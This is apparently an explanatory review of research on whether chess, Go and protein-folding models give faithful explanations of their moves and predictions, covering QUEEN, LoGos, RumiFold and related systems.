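| QUEEN | 2697 | 91.6% | 68.8% | 2.76 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2201 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 3.30 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 | 81.9% | 65.1% | 3.61 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1822 | 53.5% | 35.6% | 2.94 |
| C1-4B | Lost every game | 43.2% | Not measured | 2.16 |

Each model's rating is based on only 32 games, four against each of eight engine opponents rated from 1978 to 2865. More games would have been expensive, since a single game with GPT-5.6-Sol often cost over $15. Bhaskar and colleagues give no margins of error, but if each game counts as an independent win or loss, the standard error of QUEEN's rating is roughly 80 points.

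QUEEN's lead of almost 500 points over Gemini-3.1-Pro is far too large to be luck, but luck could easily explain the dip in the fifth round. The comparison with Grandmasters is rough, because International Masters, the next title down, have a median rating of 2560, and 32 games are too few to place QUEEN firmly in one group rather than the other. It also depends on how well engine ratings translate to human ratings, since all of QUEEN's opponents were engines.

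Both Leela and the question training were essential at the start. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced Leela with a written list of the pieces and their squares, the share of puzzles in which the language model's first move was not a mistake fell from 73.9 percent to 9.7 percent. When they kept Leela but skipped the questions, it fell to 1.3 percent. Both versions were rated 514, the rating C1-4B received for losing all its games. They ran these tests before the seven rounds, which were too expensive to repeat, so we don't know how far either version could have caught up.

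The analyses by GPT-5.6-Sol, however, were not essential for strong play. The alternative version, which started from engine-based templates, kept its early lead through the first three rounds and reached a rating of 2497, against 2346 for the main version. Besides praising the best move, its templates included tempting errors, taken from a network that predicts human moves, and showed why each one fails. Bhaskar and colleagues compared only the two versions' ratings, so their comparison doesn't show whether the templates lead to truer explanations.

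### Good moves with false reasons

QUEEN's explanations are less reliable than its moves. In the tactical puzzles, its first move was sound 91.6 percent of the time, but its whole principal variation was free of mistakes only 68.8 percent of the time. So in almost 23 percent of the puzzles, QUEEN recommended a sound move but supported it with a line that contained a serious mistake. The figure was about 16 percent for Gemini-3.1-Pro and about 17 percent for GPT-5.6-Sol.

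Part of the difference may be because QUEEN finds good moves in harder puzzles, where the rest of the line is also harder. The pattern is similar in 1,000 ordinary positions from human games, where QUEEN's first move was sound in 97.1 percent and its whole line in 66.6 percent. A flawed line matters for an explanation because it can make a move look convincing only by having the opponent answer it badly.

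QUEEN's prose has bigger problems. GPT-5.6-Sol, acting as a judge, gave it 2.76 out of 5 for conceptual coherence. On the judge's scale, a 3 means the analysis is generally correct but has serious invented patterns, and a 2 means invented patterns dominate. GPT-5.6-Luna scored higher, although it plays almost 900 points worse than QUEEN.

QUEEN and GPT-5.6-Sol both scored 3.51 on what Bhaskar and colleagues call structural coherence, which supports their claim that QUEEN approaches GPT-5.6-Sol in coherence. But the judge's instructions for that score are mainly about whether the analysis contains bad or illegal moves, which is what Stockfish filtered for during training. On fluency, QUEEN scored 4.45 and the large models scored close to 5.

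A published sample of QUEEN's output includes a small invented fact, that a black knight on f8 is still on its starting square. Black's knights start on b8 and g8, so this one must have moved. The recommended move, Qc2, is still reasonable. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of their method that invented patterns can survive the merging. They judged only the final model's prose, so it isn't clear whether seven rounds made the problem better or worse.

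The choice of judge weakens this evidence. GPT-5.6-Sol scored the explanations, but it also wrote QUEEN's first training texts and was one of the models compared. It may score its own writing, or similar writing, too highly. That bias can't fully explain QUEEN's low score, because Gemini-3.1-Pro also scored clearly higher than QUEEN. But the exact gap between 2.76 and 3.61 deserves little weight.

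The judge's prompt included Stockfish's three best lines and an automatic check of the principal variation. For claims about forks, pins or a lead in development, the judge had to rely on its own understanding of chess, and it played about 600 points worse than QUEEN in the same evaluation. QUEEN represents the board from the side of the player to move, so it sometimes calls dark squares light. The judge had instructions not to deduct anything for this error, though it would still mislead a person reading the explanation. No human players rated QUEEN's explanations. Having a few strong players check individual sentences would have provided much better evidence.

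### LLAMIA

Harini and colleagues presented LLAMIA in September 2026. LLAMIA does more of its analysis while writing than QUEEN does, because it can try out a move and get new vectors from Leela before it continues.

The small network that produces these vectors first trained on 5 million positions, while Leela and the language model, Qwen3-14B, stayed frozen. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the small network and Qwen together on tasks that included predicting human players' moves, judging how difficult or interesting a puzzle is, and commenting on games.

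The reward depended only on how well LLAMIA did each task, not on how it used Leela. Even so, trying out a move and looking at the result became its most common approach to commentary, used in 40 percent of cases. The version that received only a text summary from Leela mostly adopted the engine's top suggestion, whatever the task. Harini and colleagues argue that the summary gives a model little incentive to explore, because it contains the same few numbers however the model queries it.

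The commentary data came from 1,900 games narrated by the YouTube channel Agadmator, 100 of which were kept for testing. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, graded the commentary. LLAMIA scored 0.75 on this test, and GPT-5 with Leela as a tool scored 0.55. A fixed template filled in with Leela's output scored 0.31, and 0.39 after GPT-5 rewrote it, so better wording alone doesn't explain LLAMIA's result.

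The same kind of score also served as the reward in training. Before reinforcement learning, LLAMIA scored 0.58, hardly more than GPT-5 with Leela, so nearly all of its lead over GPT-5 came from training to raise this kind of score. The comparison with the text-only version is fairer because that version trained for the same reward, and it still ended far behind. The score covers relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency but not accuracy, although the grader had access to Leela's best lines and the original narration.

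Unlike Bhaskar and colleagues, Harini and colleagues also used human judges. Twelve players rated 1700 or higher made 180 comparisons between commentaries by LLAMIA and by the text-only version, and they preferred LLAMIA's in 72.2 percent. They also rated LLAMIA's commentaries higher on insight (by 1.7 points) and accuracy (by 1.1 points). The group was small, but the results support the claim that Leela's hidden states help a language model say more about why a move matters.

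LLAMIA is weaker evidence about a model explaining its own decisions because, like the professionals who wrote about AlphaGo, it comments on games that others played. It can also choose moves, and it solved about 91.5 percent of the test puzzles, but the study did not ask it to explain those solutions. Bhaskar and colleagues wanted to include LLAMIA in their comparison but could not because its models had not yet been released.

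## Go: when the move is right and the explanation is wrong

A language model graded QUEEN's prose, which leaves some doubt about how much worse its explanations are than its moves. In Go, human players graded LoGos, the model that learned from KataGo's annotations, and accepted nearly all of its moves but only a little over half of its explanations.

### A few Go terms

Go players name points much as chess players name squares, with columns A to T (skipping I) and row 1 at the bottom. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes its stones.

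Suppose White has stones on K10 and L10, and Black has stones on J10, K11, L11 and M10. The white group has two liberties, K9 and L9. If Black plays K9, only L9 remains, and Black threatens to capture both stones by playing there next. A move that leaves an opposing group with a single liberty is an **atari**. If the black stone on M10 were on M11 instead, White would have a third liberty at M10, and K9 would not be atari.

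A move is **sente** if the opponent has to answer it nearby, which lets the player who made it move first somewhere else. An atari is often sente, but White will give up the two white stones if a move elsewhere is worth more.

The black stones on J10 and K11 touch only diagonally, so they aren't yet one group. Black can **connect** them by playing J11. If White plays there first, White **cuts** them apart, and Black has two groups to defend.

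### How LoGos learned Go

LoGos comes in two sizes, with 7 and 32 billion weights, both built on the open Qwen2.5 language models. The text that Ma and colleagues generated from KataGo's output has four parts:

1. whose turn it is
2. several possible moves, each with a likely continuation and a win rate
3. a summary that picks the best move
4. a fixed block with the player, the move and the win rate

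They mixed these texts and the Go commentary with long worked solutions to problems in mathematics, coding and general reasoning. They wanted the model to learn about Go from the Go texts and learn to reason carefully from the worked solutions, so that nobody had to write long reasoning about Go by hand.

After this stage, LoGos could produce a flowing analysis of a position, but its moves were still at about beginner level. Reinforcement learning then improved them. LoGos wrote 16 responses to each position, and a program compared each response's reward with the rest:

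advantage of response i = (rᵢ − average of the 16 rewards) / their standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The table shows the reward for each place in KataGo's ranking.

| LoGos's move | Reward |
|---|---|
| KataGo's first choice | 0.9 to 1 |
| Second or third choice | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Fourth to tenth choice | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Any other move, in the right format | 0.1 |
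| Wrong format | 0 |

Within each range, the exact reward depended on how accurate the predicted win rate was and, for moves ranked below the first choice, on how much worse the move was than the best one.

The Go texts were essential. When Ma and colleagues skipped the first stage and applied reinforcement learning directly to other language models, none reached beginner level. When they kept the first stage but trained the smaller model to output only a move, it stayed below 50 percent on their test, compared with 88 percent when it trained on the four-part texts. Writing out alternatives helped the model learn to play, even though the texts are mostly coordinates and percentages.

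### How well LoGos plays

The test has 1,000 positions, and a move counts as right if it is among the candidates KataGo listed, which can be as many as ten. The larger version of LoGos scored 88.6 percent and the smaller one 88.1 percent. The best general-purpose model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 34.3 percent. A version of KataGo that imitates top amateurs and professionals scored 87.8 percent, and Ma and colleagues conclude that LoGos plays at a professional level.

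That conclusion is stronger than the test can support. A version of KataGo that imitates beginners scored 67.4 percent, so the test is lenient, and LoGos's lead of 0.8 points over the professional-level version could easily be chance. Ma and colleagues also ran a tournament among models of different strengths and found a correlation of 0.92 between the models' Elo ratings and test scores. This shows that the test separates weak models from strong ones, but not that it can rank the strongest.

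A single bad move can also lose an otherwise well-played game. In one game against Golaxy-GiantElephant, a Go program of roughly mid-level professional strength, LoGos was clearly ahead for 160 moves and then lost its advantage within the next 40. At one point it wrote that it had to respond to Black's move at H8, but that move wasn't sente, and KataGo preferred H16, in a different part of the board.

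Ma and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the input. LoGos received only a list of the moves so far and had to work out where the stones were, which gets harder as the game goes on. When they added a 19-by-19 grid showing every stone, accuracy stayed high even after 200 moves.

Learning Go did little harm to the model's other abilities. The larger version beat the standard chat version of Qwen2.5 on all six general tests, and the smaller one beat its counterpart on five. The reasoning data probably accounts for much of this advantage. In a fairer comparison, Ma and colleagues kept the reasoning data fixed and varied the number of Go examples from zero to 10 million. The score on a mathematics test rose from 97.0 to 97.4, while the score on difficult science questions fell from 61.9 to 60.6. This comparison covers only the first stage of training, not the reinforcement learning.

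### What human players thought of the explanations

Ma and colleagues asked Go players to judge 226 responses, rating the move and the explanation separately.

| Explanation | Good move | Bad move |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 121 | 4 |
| Ambiguous | 60 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 37 | 3 |

Of the 218 good moves, about 17 percent came with an incorrect explanation and another 28 percent with one that the players found hard to judge. Only eight moves were bad, too few to show whether bad moves have worse explanations. The players' strength is also unclear, because the main text of the paper calls them "several top amateur Go players" while the appendix describes more than twenty amateur enthusiasts.

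Some of the errors are simple. In one opening position, LoGos correctly played D17 but called it a star point, one of the nine marked points on the board. The nearest star point is D16, directly below. In another, it called F17 a "knight's move" from a stone on D17. A knight's move in Go has the same shape as in chess, but F17 is in the same row as D17, with one empty point between them.

In a third case, LoGos's explanation is vague rather than false. The model chose O4, a good move that cuts Black's stones in the lower right and punishes Black for overreaching. Its explanation was that the move neutralised Black's attack and gave White "a solid base". That description would fit many moves, and it omits the cut, which is the main reason to play O4.

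Even the responses that Ma and colleagues present as successes contain mistakes, at least in the published English translation. One, which recommends R8, places Q9 in the upper left corner, though it is on the right side of the board. Another, about White's first move, describes D16 as "attaching", which means playing right next to an enemy stone, but the only stone on the board is at Q16, twelve columns away. The same response chooses D4 partly because corners come before sides, but both moves it rejects are also in corners. If the judges overlooked mistakes like these, the true share of correct explanations is lower than their ratings suggest.

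### Why the reward left out the explanation

An obvious remedy would be to reward correct explanations as well as good moves. Ma and colleagues say they could not do this because no language model understood Go terms well enough to grade the explanations, and training one would have been a new research problem. They wrote this in 2025 and report no test of possible graders, so the much stronger models released since may be able to do the grading.

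Human graders could not have kept up with training, because they would have had to read 1,024 responses before every update, 16 for each of 64 positions.

Comparing explanations with reference texts is fast but unreliable. *Empowering LLMs in Decision Games through Algorithmic Data Synthesis* scored an earlier Go model's explanations partly by how many words they shared, in the same order, with a reference explanation. "Black's move puts the white group in atari" and "Black's move puts the black group in atari" share seven of their eight words, but the first describes a threat and the second a blunder.

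### Moving one stone

Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, tested more precisely whether a Go model's terms match the board. From real games, they built 1,000 pairs of positions that differ only in the location of one stone. In the first position of each pair, a certain move is atari and sente. KataGo gives it an average win rate of 48 percent, close to the 53 percent for an important move elsewhere. In the second position, the same move is no longer atari because of the stone's new location. Its win rate drops to about 5 percent, while the important move's falls only to 49 percent.

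They also collected 500 positions in which a move is atari but the opponent is better off ignoring it. The atari's win rate averages 4 percent, compared with 48 percent for the best move elsewhere.

The model was the smaller version of LoGos, trained further on 9,398 moves from games with human comments. For each move, it learned to output one of five Go terms, a win rate and a comment. A program assigned the terms by matching board patterns, and KataGo supplied the win rates.

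The model gave the right pair of answers, atari in the first position and something else in the second, in only 14.6 percent of pairs. In 58.1 percent, it answered atari both times. It called the move atari in about 73 percent of the first positions and 60 percent of the second, so moving the crucial stone made little difference. But for the important move elsewhere, which is not atari in either position, it got both answers right in 91.8 percent of pairs.

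Chen and colleagues suggest that the model picks out groups with few liberties but can't reliably detect whether a move leaves a group with exactly one. The results for different group sizes fit this, as the model identified 70 percent of ataris against two stones but only 58 percent of those against five or more, perhaps because it has difficulty determining which stones belong to a larger group.

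The researchers compared the model's predicted win rates for two moves and counted a preference only when one was above 50 percent and the other below. When the move was no longer atari, the model had a preference in 8.7 percent of positions, and it preferred the better move in 19.5 percent of those. When the atari was real but not worth answering, it preferred the better move in 46.7 percent of 45 cases. It could usually recognise a terrible move, though. In the first positions, it ranked the atari above a clearly bad alternative in 97.2 percent of the cases where it had a preference.

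The model's wrong terms tended to go with wrong preferences. When the move was no longer atari, the model preferred it 90.8 percent of the time if it had called the move atari and 50 percent of the time if it hadn't. These figures come from only about 65 and 22 cases, respectively. The model writes the term before it predicts the win rate, so the wrong term may have raised the prediction, or a single misreading of the board may have caused both errors. Chen and colleagues did not test which of these happened, and a test would require the kind of experiment that researchers use to check whether an explanation is faithful.

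The study covers only one model, and the extra training may have caused some of its errors. The model also had to answer almost immediately, without the long analysis that LoGos normally writes first, so the results may understate what LoGos can do. But they show that a model can use a precise term fluently without checking the condition that defines it.

### Does rewarding the move leave the text unconstrained?

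The results from LoGos fit a general argument about this kind of training:

1. The reward depends only on the move, the predicted win rate and the format.
2. Two responses that agree on all three therefore receive the same reward, whatever the rest of their text contains.
3. Many different texts can lead to the same move and win rate, and some of them are false.
4. So the reward gives no direct preference to a true text over a false one that leads to the same answer.

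The conclusion follows, but the reward can still affect the text, because LoGos is an explanation-first model. In the notation used earlier, with a now standing for the move and win rate together, the average reward for writing text e about position x is

R(e) = Σₐ p(a|x,e) · r(a)

Training favours texts that make good answers more likely. If LoGos misreads a sequence of moves, it may choose a bad move and lose reward, so training somewhat favours accuracy in that part of the text. Calling D17 a star point doesn't reduce the reward if LoGos plays D17 anyway.

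In an extreme example of text that escapes this pressure, LoGos's sample responses describe it "rolling a black stone between fingers" and waving a fan. These descriptions are false, but training did not remove them because they did no apparent harm to its moves.

However, more than half of the explanations were correct even though the reward didn't depend on them, which surprised Ma and colleagues. They note that LoGos had learned many Go terms from human commentary before reinforcement learning began. The accuracy of the explanations therefore depends on more than the reward, which does little to correct errors that leave the move unchanged.

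### What a program can check

Ordinary programs can check some statements about Go exactly, so a reward for explanations doesn't need a grader that understands all of the game. To test whether a group is in atari, a program starts from one stone, collects all the stones connected to it and lists the empty points next to them. The group is in atari if there is only one such point.

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) wrote rules for several other terms in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*. They count a move as a cut if it stops the opponent from joining two groups on the next turn and the new stone has at least two liberties, so the opponent can't capture it immediately. White's move at J11 in the earlier example meets both conditions.

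They also wrote a rule for ladders, in which one player repeatedly gives atari while the other runs in a zigzag across the board. The rule labels a move as part of a ladder if it saves a group from atari but leaves the group with exactly two liberties. White's escape to L9 after Black's atari at K9 fits the rule. To find out whether the ladder works, a program also has to play it out until the running group reaches a friendly stone or is captured.

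| Statement | How a program could check it |
|---|---|
| "D17 is a star point" | Look up the coordinates |
| "This is atari" | Count the liberties |
| "This cuts Black" | Test whether Black can still connect next turn |
| "The ladder works" | Play out the sequence |
| "This is sente" | Ask an engine to compare answering with playing elsewhere |
| "This builds influence" | No agreed test |

Checks like these would have caught LoGos's mistakes about D17, F17, Q9 and D16. Chen and colleagues suggest giving language models the results of such board calculations and of search. The calculations could also be part of a reward, if another program can reliably extract the claims from the text.

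But a true statement about a move can still be a bad reason to play it. In the 500 positions where the opponent should ignore the atari, "this is atari" passes the liberty check, yet the move loses almost every time. To catch this, the grader also has to check whether the atari is sente, which depends on the rest of the board. Chen and colleagues used KataGo and required the opponent's best move elsewhere to be at least four points better than saving the stones. The result depends on KataGo's judgement and on the four-point threshold they chose.

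Tomlin and colleagues did not attempt rules for sente or influence. Influence (the "long-range effect of stones"), *aji* (the possibilities left in a position), thickness (the strength of a group) and shape (how well a group's stones work together) are all hard to turn into a program, as these short definitions show. Human comments aren't a reliable answer key either, because they often mention things that didn't happen in the game and leave out an atari that everyone can see.

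Players need these vaguer terms to explain moves whose value depends on the whole board, as commentators did with move 37. Rewarding only claims that programs can check would push a model towards explaining moves by counting liberties, even when influence is the real reason to play them.

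## Protein folding: what a reason for a structure could be

Go players agree that a reason for a move must show why it is better than the other moves, but there is no such agreement about what counts as a reason for a protein structure. If a biologist asks why a model placed two amino acids side by side, at least four kinds of answer make sense, and only some of them are about the model.

### Four reasons for one contact

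In a hypothetical protein of 120 amino acids, a structure predictor places the lysine at position 30 about 6 ångströms from the glutamate at position 85. An ångström is a tenth of a nanometre, and researchers often count two amino acids as touching if they are within 8 ångströms of each other.

A physicist might answer that lysine has a positive charge and glutamate a negative one, so they attract each other. That may be why the real protein holds together at this point, but it explains the prediction only if the model responds to charge. Structure predictors mostly learn from known structures instead of calculating forces. When Lu and colleagues trained RumiFold to fold proteins, they penalised misplaced atoms, wrong bond lengths and collisions between atoms. They included no term for electrical attraction, so RumiFold could have learned its effects only from examples.

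An evolutionary answer points to related proteins in other species. AlphaFold 2 receives an alignment, which lists the sequences of these relatives under one another so that matching positions line up. Four relatives of the invented protein might look like this:

| Relative | Position 30 | Position 85 |
|---|---|---|
| A | lysine (+) | glutamate (−) |
| B | lysine (+) | glutamate (−) |
| C | glutamate (−) | lysine (+) |
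| D | glutamate (−) | lysine (+) |

The two positions change together. If only one had changed, two like charges would sit next to each other, and a protein with that flaw is less likely to survive in evolution. One measure of how closely two positions are linked is their mutual information:

I = Σ f(u,v) · log₂ [ f(u,v) / (f(u) · f(v)) ]

f(u,v) is the share of relatives with amino acid u at position 30 and v at position 85, f(u) is the share with u at position 30, and f(v) is the share with v at position 85. Two combinations occur in the table, each in half of the relatives, so I = 2 · ½ · log₂(½ / ¼) = 1 bit. If the positions varied independently, I would be 0. A high value suggests a contact but doesn't prove one, because both positions might touch a third, or C and D might have inherited both changes from a common ancestor.

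Some models clearly depend on this evidence. *Technical Report I*, the Calpha paper by Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), reports that the predictor OpenDDE had an average TM-score of 0.938 on 334 proteins with alignments and 0.438 without them. RumiFold and Calpha use a protein encoder trained on a huge number of separate sequences instead of alignments. Lu and colleagues say that such encoders capture the same kind of evolutionary information. But that information is spread through the encoder's weights, so there is no table of related sequences to show a biologist.

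The model may also have seen a similar protein in training, one in which the matching amino acids touch. Liu and colleagues tested how well structures can be predicted by copying alone, using the structure of each test protein's nearest match in a pool of training proteins. Copying scored 0.844 on 200 recently published structures, most of which had a relative in the pool, and 0.469 on 155 protein segments from CASP16, a structure-prediction contest. "It resembles this known protein" would often be a useful answer, because the biologist could look up the other structure.

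Finally, a model could answer that the two amino acids are 6 ångströms apart and link two neighbouring strands. A program can check this against the coordinates. *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2026) points out that a single solved structure yields thousands of checkable statements. But this answer only describes the prediction and doesn't explain why the model made it, just as saying that the rook is now on e8 doesn't explain a chess move.

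All four answers can be true at once. Because the charges attract, evolution preserved the pair, so the pair also touches in a similar protein. Checking whether an answer is true therefore can't show whether it is faithful. Testing faithfulness requires changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the prediction changes.

| Kind of reason | Answer for this contact | How to test whether the prediction depended on it |
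|---|---|---|
| Physical forces | Opposite charges attract | Replace the glutamate with a lysine and see whether the two move apart |
| Evolutionary evidence | The positions change together in relatives | Shuffle position 85 among the relatives and see whether the contact disappears |
| Known structure | The two touch in a similar protein | Retrain the model without that protein and its relatives |
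| Description | They are 6 ångströms apart | No test, because the answer names no cause |

These tests don't perfectly isolate one cause. For example, replacing the glutamate also makes the sequence less like those of relatives A and B, so a change in the prediction could have either cause.

### No line of play

A principal variation helps a chess player because every step is a legal move and the line ends in a position the player can judge. Protein folding has no opponent and no legal moves. A real protein does pass through intermediate shapes as it folds, but protein-folding models learn only from finished structures, so their intermediate steps are steps in a calculation rather than stages of folding. Calpha's structure head, for example, gradually turns random noise into coordinates, and the half-finished coordinates contain nothing a biologist could check.

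Chess explanations also compare the chosen move with alternatives, but structure predictors often produce no serious alternative. When Liu and colleagues had Calpha predict each protein 16 times, the best and worst predictions differed by only 0.03 to 0.09 in TM-score on average.

Some proteins are exceptions because they switch between two shapes. Ma and colleagues, who developed ProtTeX, sampled 100 structures for each of nine such proteins and found good matches to both shapes for six. A full explanation for a protein of this kind would have to cover when it takes each shape.

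The closest counterpart to a line of play is probably an experiment in which someone changes one amino acid and predicts the structure again. This shows what the prediction depends on, but each question requires a separate run of the model, and someone still has to interpret the results.

### What people have written about proteins

Chess developers could draw on hundreds of thousands of human comments about moves. People have written a lot about proteins too, but mostly about what the proteins do.

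The main source is Swiss-Prot, the expert-reviewed part of the public protein database UniProt. ProtTeX's function data cover about 429,000 proteins from Swiss-Prot, with questions about what a protein does, which processes it takes part in, where in the cell it is found and which familiar segments it contains. Another 264,000 examples describe subunits, the separate chains that join to form a larger protein. These examples come closest to structure, but they cover which chains join together and don't explain the shape of any one chain.

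In *STELLA*, Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to describe a protein's function from its sequence and structure. They report an "acute scarcity" of good protein–text pairs. They used the same data for both stages of training and had an older chat model, Llama-2-13B-Chat, write richer questions and answers for a fifth of their free-text examples.

When they cleaned the data, Xiao and colleagues removed references to scientific articles and the codes that record what kind of evidence supports an entry. This makes the descriptions easier to read, but even for a protein's function, a model trained on them learns the conclusion, such as that the protein repairs DNA, without learning how biologists know it.

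RumiFold's function training included labels for individual amino acids, such as those that carry out an enzyme's reaction, in about 62,000 proteins. These labels can support a claim about function, but they don't explain the fold.

A program could generate reasons for folds, much as QUEEN's alternative templates did for chess. It could find pairs of oppositely charged residues in a known structure, measure how closely their positions are linked in an alignment, and put both facts into a sentence. The sentences would be mostly correct, but a model that learned to write them might still predict structures in some other way.

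### How RumiFold folds and describes a protein

RumiFold builds on Qwen3-8B, a general chat model. Lu and colleagues froze its original weights and trained about 700 million additional ones. In the first folding pass, each amino acid's hidden state can draw on all the others, whereas when the model processes ordinary text, each word can draw only on earlier words. In the second pass, the model adds the results of the first to the protein encoder's vectors and processes the protein again.

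Of the nine numbers that the structure head outputs for each amino acid, three give a position t and the other six fix a rotation R. The program places each atom of the protein's backbone at

p = R · u + t

where u is the atom's place in a standard template of one amino acid.

RumiFold answers the user's question in a third pass. For each word of the answer, it can draw on the vectors that each of its 36 layers stored for each amino acid during the second folding pass. Lu and colleagues call these stored vectors the protein's memory. Since the text can't change the memory, a written reason can't have caused the structure and can at best report something about how it was produced.

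Lu and colleagues graded RumiFold's answers about distances and contacts against its own predicted structure, but an early analysis showed that it was answering some questions from the encoder's vectors without using the fold. They therefore added noise to the input for a quarter of the questions to make RumiFold fold the protein badly. They graded those answers against the bad fold, so an answer that was right about the real protein could be marked wrong.

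In a later test, RumiFold gave distances within its own structure with an average error of 2.6 ångströms, and it picked the nearer of two segments 92 percent of the time. Lu and colleagues then disabled seven attention heads, the parts of a language model that control which other positions a word draws on. They did this only while RumiFold read the question, so the fold stayed the same. The average error rose to 6.6 ångströms, but RumiFold still named the amino acid at a given position 96 percent of the time. Disabling seven randomly chosen heads made no difference.

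This is good evidence that RumiFold's distance answers depend on its fold. None of the chess or Go models had a comparable check that their text described their own calculations. But even a reliable report of a distance only describes the prediction.

### Changing the memory

Lu and colleagues also tested whether RumiFold's answers about function depend on the folded states. They used 1,448 enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions) that RumiFold had not been trained on and had correctly identified as having catalytic activity. They replaced the amino acids that carry out the reaction, and two neighbours on each side, with alanine, a small and fairly unreactive amino acid. They then ran RumiFold on each altered protein from the start.

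When Lu and colleagues replaced the amino acids at a few positions, RumiFold stopped calling the protein catalytic in 32 percent of cases. Replacing the same number of amino acids elsewhere changed only 3 percent of the answers. The researchers then kept the altered sequence but restored RumiFold's original memory at the replaced positions, which recovered 90 percent of the lost answers. Restoring the memory at other positions recovered only 3 percent. So the lost answers depended heavily on what RumiFold had stored at those few positions.

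They could also make RumiFold list a function that a protein didn't have. They averaged the memory of proteins that bind RNA, subtracted the average for proteins that don't, and added the difference to the memory of other proteins. RumiFold then listed RNA binding for 76 percent of these proteins. The same method added calcium binding for 46 percent but ATP binding for only 9 percent. It also removed many other functions, leaving only 14 to 57 percent of those RumiFold had listed before. A random change of the same size left 84 to 89 percent and never added the target function.

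In another experiment, Lu and colleagues tested the role of the three-dimensional structure more directly. They blanked out about seven amino acids that touch an enzyme's active site in the folded protein but are far from it along the chain. RumiFold's written answer changed for 16 percent of proteins, compared with 3 percent when they blanked out similar amino acids far from the site.

These experiments show that the folded states affect what RumiFold writes about function. But RumiFold answered "catalytic" for most enzymes even without their catalytic amino acids, probably because the rest of the protein still looks like an enzyme. It also predicted the effects of single mutations poorly, changing its answer for 12 percent of mutations known to weaken or destroy a protein's activity and for 7 percent of those known to have no effect.

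### One histidine in TMEM68

Lu and colleagues' most detailed example is a human protein called TMEM68. Biologists already knew its enzyme family, but experiments first showed in 2023 that it makes triacylglycerol, a type of fat. It stops doing so if a mutation changes the histidine at position 130.

Lu and colleagues left TMEM68 and its closer relatives out of the main function training. A later training stage included the cow version, which is 93 percent identical, but only with general labels about membranes. When asked whether TMEM68 has catalytic activity, RumiFold gave "yes" a probability of 0.85. When it named the function, it put 11 percent of its attention on histidine 130, more than on any of the protein's other 323 amino acids.

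Attention alone doesn't prove that the histidine mattered, so Lu and colleagues erased the memory at that one position. The probability of "yes" fell to 0.65, and the probability of the more specific answer, acyltransferase activity, fell from 0.68 to 0.53. Erasing any one of 24 other positions, equally buried but some distance away, had no measurable effect.

This is impressive for a model that had no label for the site, but Lu and colleagues say that a biologist would have expected the same histidine from comparing TMEM68 with related enzymes. They chose this protein as an example and don't claim that the method works in general. Across 369 other enzymes, RumiFold's attention identified known active sites only about as well as a simple measure of how buried each amino acid is.

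The histidine is part of the reason for RumiFold's answer about function. The researchers found this dependence by erasing parts of the memory, not by having RumiFold examine itself. The experiment doesn't explain why RumiFold placed the histidine where it did.

### When RumiFold states its evidence

One stage of training taught RumiFold to write down the important amino acids and their distances, then what they imply, and finally the protein's function. For a zinc-binding enzyme, for example, it correctly listed three histidines that hold the zinc and then named the right type of enzyme.

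Lu and colleagues checked 113 answers of this kind. Both the amino acids and the function were right in 57, only one was right in 38, and both were wrong in 18. In one answer, RumiFold correctly identified an aspartate as the active site of an enzyme but called the protein a serine protease, a type that relies on a different amino acid.

RumiFold's output also seems to depend little on the evidence it states. Lu and colleagues found that when RumiFold writes a statement such as "binds zinc at Cys 14", erasing the model's memory of the amino acids named leaves the statement unchanged 93 percent of the time. Having RumiFold write its evidence first lowered its average score for function prediction from 0.682 to 0.624. The score was about the same when Lu and colleagues moved the evidence to random positions (0.623) or used evidence from a different protein (0.625).

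RumiFold's answers about distances track its fold closely, while its answers about evidence look like reasoning but mostly aren't. The difference probably comes from training, which required the distance answers to match RumiFold's own coordinates, even when the fold was bad, but taught the evidence answers to imitate database entries.

### Calpha and chat models without tools

Liu and colleagues' more ambitious long-term aim is for Calpha's reasoning in ordinary language to affect the structure it predicts. A scientist could then ask for the shape a protein takes when it binds another molecule, or Calpha could revise a prediction after identifying what was wrong with it.

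In the first version, which is much simpler, the chat model, Qwen3.5-9B, either answers in text or outputs the special token that calls the structure head. A small connecting network passes the amino acids' hidden states from nine points in the chat model to the head, which receives no other information about the protein.

When a question called for a structure, Calpha output the folding token every time for four of five types of request, including wordings unlike those in its training, and at least 95.5 percent of the time for the fifth. When the question didn't call for a structure, it output the token in at most 1.4 percent of cases.

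Calpha's ability to recognise a folding request doesn't show that it can reason about a fold. Liu and colleagues say they have not measured whether an instruction or a line of reasoning changes the predicted coordinates. They tested folding accuracy with only one fixed request, so it isn't clear whether a rewording that still triggers folding gives an equally good structure. If Calpha processes text from left to right, an instruction placed before the sequence could in principle influence the structure, which would make this fairly easy to test.

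Liu and colleagues also tested how well current chat models predict structures without a structure head. They gave four models the sequences of 180 proteins, each at most 300 amino acids long, and asked for the position of one atom per amino acid. The models, which could not use tools, returned readable coordinates for 707 of the 720 requests, and the other 13 were scored as zero. The table gives the average TM-scores for 60 proteins from each test set, with a random chain of points for comparison.

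| Model | CASP16 | FoldBench | Recent structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.224 | 0.208 | 0.198 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.196 | 0.213 | 0.196 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.187 | 0.197 | 0.162 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.178 | 0.158 | 0.147 |
| Random chain | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.138 |

Scores from 0.147 to 0.224 are barely better than chance and far below the 0.5 that usually indicates the right overall fold. Writing out hundreds of coordinates as text is awkward, so the scores may understate how much information the models have about a protein's general shape. Still, they suggest that a chat model's ability to write about charges and water-repelling cores helps little in producing a structure. Any explanation these models give of an AlphaFold structure is about a prediction they could not have made.

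### Describing before or after folding

ProtTeX can write a description before it outputs a structure, so the description could affect the structure it predicts. In a test on 500 proteins, Ma and colleagues found that structures were more accurate when ProtTeX wrote a description first than when it predicted them directly from the sequence.

ProtTeX was also tested in the opposite order, predicting a protein's structure before answering a question about it. The task was to say where in the cell each of 1,978 proteins with fewer than 400 amino acids is found. Predicting the structure first improved exact-match accuracy by 49.6 percent compared with answering directly.

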